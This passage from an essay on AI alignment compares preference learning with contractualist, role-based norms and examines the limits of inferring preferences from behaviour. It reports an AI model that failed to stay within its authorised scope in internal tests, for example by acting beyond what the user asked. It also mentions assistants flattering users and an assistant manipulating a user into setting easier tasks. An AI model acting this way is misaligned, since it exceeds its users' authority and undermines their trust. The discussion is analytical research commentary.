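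Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution supports Shah on the method, since training on principles in ordinary language changed how the model behaved. But the people judging the examples have to agree well enough on what P means. They would probably agree on whether a chatbot had claimed to be human. If they disagreed about what was fair, the training signal would contain their disagreement, and the developer would still need a way to resolve it.

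### How the order of progress matters

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, explained most clearly what the two sides would have to settle. Kosoy compared progress in three areas: AI capabilities, aligning one system with one user, and aligning all systems with society. If capabilities outrun both kinds of alignment, powerful AI serves nobody and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If only single-user alignment keeps up, a small minority may gain absolute power, or rival factions may go to war. If both keep up, everyone can benefit.

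Kosoy generally preferred the second outcome to the first. How to divide research effort then depends on how quickly each kind of alignment would advance anyway, how difficult each is, whether one depends on the other, and how bad life would be for people outside the ruling minority. Someone who expects companies to solve single-user alignment in time should work on social alignment, while someone who thinks social alignment will become easy once single-user alignment is solved should work on the single-user problem. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus, and wanted more detailed arguments about these questions.

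Christiano asked why a firm or a government couldn't use single-user methods to represent its shareholders or citizens. Kosoy answered that someone would have to decide which inputs fairly represented the group, and that a powerful system might amplify any fault in that decision. Anyone who hijacked the system's controls would also gain enormous power. Giving each person a separate assistant would avoid that danger, but the assistants would need to be good at cooperating, and richer people and organisations could still use AI to extend their existing advantages. Christiano remained sceptical that an AI system that combined everyone's wishes was a likely way to reach a good outcome, or a desirable replacement for the state.

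Krueger has since developed a related worry about institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, argues that states and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve people, even without a sudden AI takeover. If this is right, Christiano's plan to rely on existing institutions has a serious problem, because AI would weaken one of the pressures that make them worth relying on. However, the argument is only about what could happen, and it doesn't show that better voting rules for AI systems would prevent it.

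### Fitting into a society

Critch replied to Christiano that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier or more likely to survive. It might just speed up whatever the society was already doing. He therefore wanted systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. He thought this would require them to be transparent, and beneficial and fair in ways that other people can recognise. Otherwise people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured, and that instability would increase the risk of catastrophe.

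Critch considered whether a perfectly aligned system would redesign itself to be more transparent and fair if its user would be better off in a stable society. He preferred to build those features in from the start, partly because he thought this was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%. He also said in the interview that asking a superintelligent machine to work out how society should be organised was valid as mathematics but unlikely to happen. As institutions came close to having such a machine, they would turn against each other because one of them might impose its plan on everyone.

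The festival example suggests that transparency matters most. A traveller has little reason to accept a rule against spare rooms if she can't tell whether other people's assistants obey it. Knowing her preferences better wouldn't help, since she already wants everyone to follow the rule. But it is less clear that the example calls for computational social choice in particular, and Critch himself scores interpretability and accountability slightly higher.

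Critch's answer also does not refute much of Christiano's first point. A transparent and apparently fair system could still try to do something nobody wants if its developers couldn't control its goals. Critch did not deny this, but he thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe, and he attributed the largest share of his estimated probability of extinction to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether companies can be trusted to solve the single-user problem.

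### What companies have solved so far

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch predicted that single-user alignment would not be neglected because it is so profitable. This prediction has largely held. Within a few years, RLHF went from training simulated robots to training chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, and companies did much of the work.

He also predicted that commercial incentives would solve much of what people call alignment, but this prediction has held up less well. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A travel assistant would fail in a similar way if it bought a flight when its user had asked it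 only to compare flights. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent such behaviour and some of the largest resources in the industry, but had not managed to prevent it by the time it wanted to release the model.

This supports Christiano and Nisan's view of how difficult the problem is. It does not show that more preference learning would have fixed it, since a system may learn what its user wants and still exceed the authority she gave it. It also does not refute Critch's account of deployment. OpenAI held the model back when it failed a reliability test, much as he would have expected, and on his view a quick fix would mainly have brought the release forward.

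The GPT-4o update of April 2025, by contrast, is closer to Christiano's picture, in which strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another, because OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its expert testers' doubts. The two cases also suggest that incentives work better when a company has a test for the fault. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its scope, but its release checks for GPT-4o had not covered flattery.

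Critch's prediction that companies would neglect the problems of groups is harder to assess. Anthropic helped to run the experiment with a public constitution, and researchers at Google DeepMind worked on Nash learning, so companies have not ignored disagreement among users. In the interview, Critch hoped that fairness, transparency and accountability would become profitable in a second wave. He expected lasting neglect of cooperation between systems that belong to different companies and countries, especially where no single regulator has authority over them all. A customer can complain to OpenAI if its assistant books the wrong flight, but no company is obviously to blame if a hundred assistants together book every hotel room in a town.

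## The case for agreed norms and roles in place of preferences

Every traveller has a reason to accept a rule against holding spare hotel rooms, even though each would prefer an exception for themselves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should generally follow norms of this kind, which suit each system's role and which people with different values could accept. On their view, people's preferences are useful evidence about the norms, but satisfying those preferences should not be a system's ultimate aim.

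They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
- Being rational means maximising expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
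- A system is aligned with several people if it satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most alignment methods, including inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, rely on at least two of these assumptions. They also admit that their paper covers too much to refute any of the assumptions decisively.

### Options that a person cannot rank

People are known to make systematic mistakes, which weakens the claim about how they act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that better psychological models can deal with many of these mistakes. Their deeper objection is to the utility function itself. If every option gets a number, then for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Some choices don't seem to fit either description. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating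 to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, because freedom and security matter to her in such different ways. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both.

This could just be a tie, but philosophers have a test for that. Suppose the second country adds a grant of £1,000. If the options had been tied, the grant would settle the matter:

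if u(stay) = u(go), then u(go with grant) > u(stay)

She may still be as torn as before, even though she would certainly rather emigrate with the grant than without it. No single set of numbers can represent all three attitudes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people's preference rankings are incomplete. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

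Even a clear preference may reveal little about the reasons behind it. If our traveller chose Lisbon over Oslo for the sunshine, her assistant might suggest Seville next year, but Seville would be a poor guess if she chose Lisbon because her sister lives there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those judgments against one another where she can, and then acts.

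They accept utility functions for narrow tasks like travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort. A single score may therefore work well for an assistant that books flights, but not for one that advises someone on whether to emigrate.

### Whether a rational agent needs a complete ranking

Defenders of utility theory could reply that she ought to have a complete ranking, because other people can exploit her if she doesn't. Suppose she holds the offer to emigrate with the grant. Someone offers to let her exchange it for staying, and she agrees because she prefers neither. He then offers to let her exchange staying for emigrating without the grant, and she agrees again. She has lost £1,000 through two exchanges that each seemed harmless.

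Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with an argument from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen. She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up emigration with the grant, so she refuses emigration without it. She can avoid this loss without ranking freedom against security. But her choices now depend on earlier offers, which some decision theorists consider irrational.

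Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are worth having. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that gaps in an AI system's preference ranking could make it safer. An assistant that tries to maximize its total reward across all its tasks could gain by persuading its user to set easier ones. It would lack that incentive if it had no preference between one sequence of tasks and another. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

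### Preferences shaped by hardship

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. For example, a tenant who has spent ten winters in a flat she couldn't afford to heat may sincerely say that she likes it at 14°C. If her income rises, an assistant that matches her preferences will keep the flat cold, although on reflection she might value comfort and health more than her habit suggests.

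A common remedy is to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This helps if she keeps her home cold because she is wrong about the price of gas, but not if she knows the price and has simply stopped minding the cold, since she isn't missing any facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant built to satisfy her current preferences may end up manipulating them.

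They would have the assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps her understand hard choices but leaves them to her. It gives weight to the values behind her requests, lets those values change without steering them, and respects other people. In the cold flat, it might mention that she can now afford to heat it to 19°C, then let her decide.

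Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already teaches something like this, even if researchers describe it differently. The people who labelled answers for InstructGPT judged whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. Their comparisons were therefore evidence about a standard for assistants. The argument is persuasive, and it makes the proposal less radical than it seems, because developers could keep collecting comparisons as long as they were careful about what they asked people to compare.

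However, the ideal gives designers a lot of discretion. They have to decide whether the tenant likes 14°C because of hardship or just enjoys cold rooms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones.

### From combined preferences to acceptable terms

A developer who adds up several people's preferences may be adding up answers to the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them saying yes. If the developer only wants to know what users would enjoy, it can count the answers equally. But the answers don't show whether the chatbot should generate the stories, and the developer might have good reason to give the copyright holders a veto.

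A single system that maximised everyone's combined preferences would also face practical obstacles. It would have to infer a vast number of preferences and plan for all of them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider computationally intractable. They doubt that any company or government able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. Even an impartial system would concentrate immense power.

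Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative draws on contractualism, a family of views in moral and political philosophy that bases rules on what the people affected could agree to. Some versions require only that everyone gains relative to a fair starting point. T. M. Scanlon's version, which they find more attractive, requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The rules would differ by system, so self-driving cars would obey the rules of the road and assistants would have their own rules.

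Suppose a landlord and his tenant share an assistant that controls the electronic lock on her flat. They rate three possible rules for letting him in, on scales we assume are comparable. The last two columns show what happens if years of surprise visits have made her mind them less.

| When the landlord may enter | Landlord | Tenant | Sum | Tenant, years later | Sum, years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
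| Whenever he likes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| With a day's notice, or in an emergency | 6 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Only if she agrees each time | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At first, requiring a day's notice has the highest sum of ratings. Years later, letting him enter whenever he likes has the highest sum, though nothing has changed except that he has worn her down. Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them doesn't help, because the highest product also moves from a day's notice, at 42, to unrestricted entry, at 50.

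An assistant that followed agreed norms would depend less on how the tenant feels about the landlord's visits. She can reasonably reject surprise visits because the flat is her home, even if she has grown used to them. The landlord can't reasonably reject a rule requiring a day's notice, because he can still make repairs and deal with a burst pipe. English law already requires at least 24 hours' written notice before a landlord inspects a rented home for repairs, so the designer needn't invent this rule.

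Preferences still matter here. If the tenant prefers mornings, the assistant can book the plumber for a morning. If she doesn't mind surprise visits, she can waive the notice, but the assistant shouldn't assume she has waived it just because she has stopped complaining.

A defender of aggregation might say that the problem is the tenant's ratings, not the method of adding them up. If the sum used the preferences she would hold on reflection, it would favour a day's notice again. That may be right, but someone has to decide which of her two sets of ratings should count. That seems hard to do without some idea of what a tenant is entitled to.

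### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the people involved

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published norms for their assistants. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged.

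An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out that ranking in five levels. Root rules come first, and only OpenAI can write them and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them between products or groups of users. Instructions from developers, who build applications on the model, rank third, and instructions from users rank fourth. Guidelines rank lowest, and context is enough to override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

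If a letting agency built the application for the tenant's lock, the agency would be the developer and the tenant a user. The agency's instructions would override hers unless they broke one of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects them to lose business if they restrict their users too much. That expectation is plausible for a shopping application, but a tenant may not be able to change her letting agency without moving house.

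OpenAI protects third parties by limiting what a model may do for its user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes examples from the October 2026 version of the rules. In one, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, ChatGPT writes an invitation to a birthday outing for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, and suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. Neither the airline nor the friend gives ChatGPT instructions, but the rules treat both as stakeholders.

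According to thezvi, OpenAI moved one such protection, its principle on controlling side effects, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), and then to users. The order is not strict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it isn't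 working for. If it negotiates rent for a landlord, it must not deceive the tenant, although it need not argue the tenant's side.

Thezvi sees a growing difference in style, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. Both approaches set norms for a role, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but landlords and tenants have not negotiated these norms. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also collects public comments and has made many changes in response, but commenting on a rule does not give people the power to reject it.

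### Using a model to draft common ground

The Habermas Machine offers one way to involve more people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select one statement. The members criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

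The experiments involved 5,734 people in total. Participants preferred the system's statements to human mediators' statements 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process. The more successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

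The 56% is a modest lead, but it shows that a model can draft statements at least as acceptable as the human mediators' in this setting. However, the statements participants endorsed didn't bind them to anything. A landlord and tenant might both endorse "visits should respect privacy and allow necessary repairs" and still argue about a particular visit.

Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, raised two other concerns. Some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement that affects them disproportionately. The process gives participants no chance to explain their feelings to one another and so develop some empathy. The second concern is awkward for a system named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based legitimate agreement on people giving one another reasons. The researchers acknowledged that their system doesn't check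 facts or keep a discussion on topic.

The Habermas Machine relies heavily on the methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. It learns each person's preferences, combines them with a voting rule, and uses the result to choose the wording of a possible agreement. This is compatible with treating preferences as evidence, but it suggests that agreed norms may be hard to reach without preference learning.

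### Interpreting the rule

Even after people agree on a norm, someone has to interpret it. Suppose a damp patch is spreading across the tenant's ceiling while she is away. The rule allows the landlord in without notice in an emergency but doesn't settle whether damp counts as one. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which needs something like case law because its drafters can't anticipate every case. It also argues that greater intelligence won't remove the difficulty, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

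To decide about the damp, the assistant has to estimate how much damage a day's delay would do and how much the tenant would mind a visit. The second estimate requires preference learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this because they regard preferences as proxies for a person's values. They therefore disagree with preferentists mostly about cases where a preference conflicts with the norm, as happened when the tenant got used to surprise visits.

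Examples can help a model interpret a rule, but only if they are hard enough. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The invented bereavement may be one of these, since almost everyone would reject the lie. An example about the damp patch would be harder to write and probably more useful.

Recording the reason for a rule may help too. Li describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues for "thick" models of value, which include a justification for each norm. They worry that a system that learns only a list of values may adopt norms produced by manipulation, addiction or unequal power. If the assistant knows that the notice rule exists to protect the tenant's privacy, it has some basis for objecting when the landlord asks to put a camera in her hallway.

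### Choosing who takes part, and what to do when they disagree

Someone also has to decide whose agreement counts. Li supports role-specific norms and gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and advocacy for patients while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Combining the two groups' preferences could hide that difference. But asking nurses and physicians to agree on norms for the hospital's AI system would leave out patients unless someone invited them too.

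Li also warns that participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities, because they depend on people having the means to work out and communicate what they value. Landlords often have associations and lawyers, which many tenants lack. In a city with few vacant flats, a tenant might sign a lease that allows surprise visits because she would otherwise have nowhere to live. Her signature would then be no better a guide to a fair rule than the preferences she formed after years of those visits.

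Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that an agreement has to be fair, and that one made under such pressure is not. This is a good answer, but somebody still has to decide what fairness requires. A developer who adds up utilities must similarly decide how much weight each person gets. Contractualism has the advantage that a tenant can understand and dispute a reason such as "this is your home" more easily than a weight of 0.5.

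The parties may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is less serious than it looks. Like Conitzer and colleagues, they suggest separate systems, at least where one person's system has little effect on others. Where the effects are serious, they argue, people have a strong incentive to agree at least on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome. These are reasonable points, but the landlord and tenant have to share a lock, and people who agree that safety matters may still disagree about how much inconvenience it justifies.

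Their remaining suggestion is to use the norms that people would agree to, without making them negotiate each one. This would save a great deal of time, but the assistant would have to predict what the landlord and tenant would accept if they bargained fairly, when it has only observed how they behave under an unfair lease. To do that, it would need to know which of their choices express what they value and which result from habit, pressure or mistakes.

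## Whether preferences can be inferred without a model of how people think

An assistant that sees a tenant accept surprise visits without complaint can't tell from that alone whether she doesn't mind them or has given up complaining. It needs some account of how her preferences turn into behaviour. Critch and Krueger call this B in their equation B(p) = b, where p is her preferences and b is her behaviour. B covers her beliefs, attention, memory and planning, as well as how she puts things into words.

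A model of how people think should account for attention, which is easy to overlook. Critch and Krueger imagine a law firm whose chief executive has long wanted a certain company as a client. The company sends her a long email that ends by asking whether the firm would represent it. She is busy that week, misses the last line and replies "Thanks for the update." A system that assumes she read the whole email would conclude that she doesn't want the client. Her human assistant guesses what happened and asks her to read it again.

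### The doctor and the penicillin

Overlooking a person's false beliefs can lead to much worse inferences about what they want. In another of Critch and Krueger's examples, a doctor prescribes penicillin for an ear infection to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it. An intern who assumes that all her beliefs are correct must conclude that either the patient is no longer allergic or the doctor wants to harm him. A sensible intern would instead suspect that she doesn't know about the allergy, and would ask her.

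Suppose that the patient is certainly still allergic, that one doctor in 10,000 would want to harm him, and that one in 100 would overlook the allergy. A system that assumes doctors always know their patients' histories must conclude that the doctor wants to harm him, because nothing else in its model could produce the prescription. A system that allows for ignorance finds an oversight about 100 times as likely as malice. Both systems use the same rate of malice and the same prescription, and differ only in B.

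Critch and Krueger call the missing skill "belief inference." One approach treats a person as planning with incomplete information, then searches for the combination of beliefs and desires that best explains what she does. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine tried a version of this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. Players crashed less often when software estimated how each of them thought the controls worked and translated their key presses into the movements they seemed to expect.

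However, a system that can attribute mistakes to people can explain their behaviour in many more ways. If the traveller keeps booking dawn flights, the system could infer that she loves them, or that she hates them and misreads the timetable each time.

### Why any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person's preferences as a reward function and how she thinks as a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation can't work out what she wants.

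Suppose the traveller always takes a dawn flight over a mid-morning one. She may like dawn flights and be good at getting what she likes. She may dislike them and reliably choose whatever she likes least. Or she may care about neither and book the dawn flight by reflex.

| How she chooses | Reward for the dawn flight | Reward for the mid-morning flight | Flight she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Dawn |
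| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dawn |
| Always picks dawn, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Dawn |

Every reward function is compatible with everything she does, because the planner in the reflex explanation produces the same bookings whatever the rewards are. Observing a rational person in a wide enough variety of tasks can narrow down her preferences, but it doesn't help here, since the planner can be extended to include her new choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a machine does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its regret (the value it loses by not acting optimally) at least half of the worst possible.

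Most people would reject the last two explanations as absurd, and scientists often reject absurd theories because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether favoring simpler explanations would lead to the right one. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

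Any correct explanation has to reproduce the traveller's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. But turning that program into any of the explanations in the table takes only a few more lines. For example, the extra lines could give a reward of 1 to whatever action the program outputs and 0 to every other action, then pick the action with the highest reward. These explanations are therefore about as simple as a correct explanation can be.

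The true explanation of a person's choices is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the claim that the true explanation is longer with examples, and call it a conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

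Their argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the true planner and the true reward function leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program hardly any longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex, but neither appears to solve the problem.

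People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. They hope a minimal set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer preferences.

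Looking inside a person's head might help to infer their preferences. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her action is the same either way, but the steps that led to it are different. But to read those steps, an observer would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents his confidence.

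The theorem is sound, but it applies to an observer that assumes nothing, and designers don't have to build one. In practice, it matters more how much a designer has to assume and how bad the results are if those assumptions are slightly wrong.

### What an 80% choice rate leaves open

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If u is the traveller's utility function, she chooses flight A over flight B with probability

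P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra number, β, for how reliably she chooses what she prefers. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it rises she makes fewer mistakes. A negative β would mean she tends to choose what she likes less. A designer who assumes that β is positive has already ruled out the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she chooses.

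The strength of her preference remains unknown. If she takes A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so

β × [u(A) − u(B)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The gap in utility could be 1.39 if β is 1, or 13.9 if β is 0.1. She may care a lot and book carelessly, or care little and book carefully. Watching her make a thousand more choices would measure the 80% more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the utility gap from β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) usually leaves β out because changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

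For many tasks, the missing scale doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a system that assumes the wrong positive value of β still ranks every policy in the same order as the person would. Prices can help too. If a £20 discount on B makes her equally likely to choose either flight, then A is worth £20 more to her, whatever β is. The missing scale becomes a problem when the assistant has to compare her preferences with those of someone else, to whom £20 may matter much more or much less.

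### How small errors in B spread

Other errors in B can be much more damaging. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank every policy in the same order. They proved that if a system is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how the world responds to her actions, nobody can guarantee that the reward it infers will be within 0.5 of the true one. Reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated. A small error in recording what she does can push the distance close to 1.

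Suppose the assistant thinks that the traveller values a reward tomorrow at 0.99 of the same reward today, when the real figure is 0.98. Imagine a strange reward function that gives her 990 points for arriving in Lisbon and takes away 1,000 when she leaves the next day. The trip's net value on arrival depends on the discount:

With the assumed discount: 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0

With her real discount: 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10

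(Subtracting 10 points for each extra day keeps longer stays in balance under the assumed discount.) The assistant expects these extra points to have no effect on her behaviour, so it can't use that behaviour to tell whether they belong in her reward function. They would make every overnight trip to Lisbon worth 10 points more to her. If all the numbers were 100 times larger, each trip would be worth another 1,000 points, even though the error in the discount would be just as small.

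Errors of this size are likely in practice, because researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. But Skalse and Abate's results concern what can be guaranteed, so they don't show that a typical inference would go this badly. A designer could exclude reward functions with a 1,000-point penalty for leaving Lisbon. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of these errors, as long as the true reward function remains among them. Carey also worried that programmers might unintentionally exclude the true reward function.

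### Writing people's mistakes into the model

The other option is to make B more accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes efforts to add detail to B by hand from efforts to learn B from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds detail by hand to the model of how people think. It allows for false beliefs and for temptation, and it represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30.

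In the main example, a character walks around a small grid of restaurants. She heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The software infers that she probably values the café more, because she set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. Another character takes a longer route to the café, which the software can explain as an attempt to avoid temptation. It also considers other explanations, such as that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

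Evans and colleagues had no independent way to know what a fictional character wanted, so they compared the software's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated several explanations of a route and gave the highest scores to those involving temptation. In the second, 71 participants with less background information wrote their own explanations, and the three types most likely by their account matched the software's. Finally, 50 participants saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The software gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought she did. A model that did not include temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

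The last result is weaker than it looks. Its margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The comparison also assumes that people are good at judging what others want. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation and call for a better standard.

A designer who adds a bias by hand might also choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that explains everything by temptation might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

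Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some of these simulated people were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and some also made random errors. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer what each one wanted. They then measured what share of the maximum reward a machine could earn for the simulated person by acting on those inferred preferences.

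| What the system started with | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| 7,000 examples in which it knew what the person wanted | 89.5% |
| No such examples, but an assumption that people plan fairly well | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption that people never make mistakes | 67.0% |

Learning the biases helped on average, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known examples. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for people who make mistakes, because when the simulated person made random errors, the exact planner earned less than 9% and the network earned 91%.

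The most revealing test removed the assumption that people plan fairly well, so the system had to learn the planner and the rewards together without it. The system earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, it predicted 72% of her actions on new grids, compared with 64% when it started from the assumption. It made these better predictions while learning almost nothing useful about what she wanted, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

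All these simulated people planned the same way on every grid, whereas real people may plan flights more carefully than hotels. Designers also need examples in which they already know what someone wants. Laidlaw and colleagues had such examples for their Minecraft assistant because they knew which house each player was trying to build. Such examples would be much harder to collect for someone deciding whether to emigrate.

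### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to understand. They simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. Those who planned far ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way. Among drivers who planned only a few steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, so their preferences could be inferred from their mistakes.

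The drivers had one of four possible sets of preferences. A system that knew how far ahead they planned learned roughly half of what there was to learn about their preferences when they planned three steps ahead, about 40% when they planned five, and almost nothing when they planned seven. In a separate test on 20 small random worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested made preferences easier to infer at some level of strength, and the exception was the kind based on loss aversion. The system benefited because it had the correct model of each irrationality.

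When Chan and colleagues gave the system the standard assumption of noisy rationality instead, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. For one pair of similar biases, both forms of short-sightedness, even confusing the two did less harm than assuming noisy rationality.

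This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that modest assumptions may be enough. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Chan and colleagues measured average results over a short list of 64 possible rewards in each random world. Such a short list leaves out most of the strange rewards that cause trouble in the worst case. However, the study involved no real people, and real people have several biases at once.

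The earlier dispute over literal and pedagogic robots was also about B, so even in 2026 researchers disagreed about the right B for someone adding a single block to a structure.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

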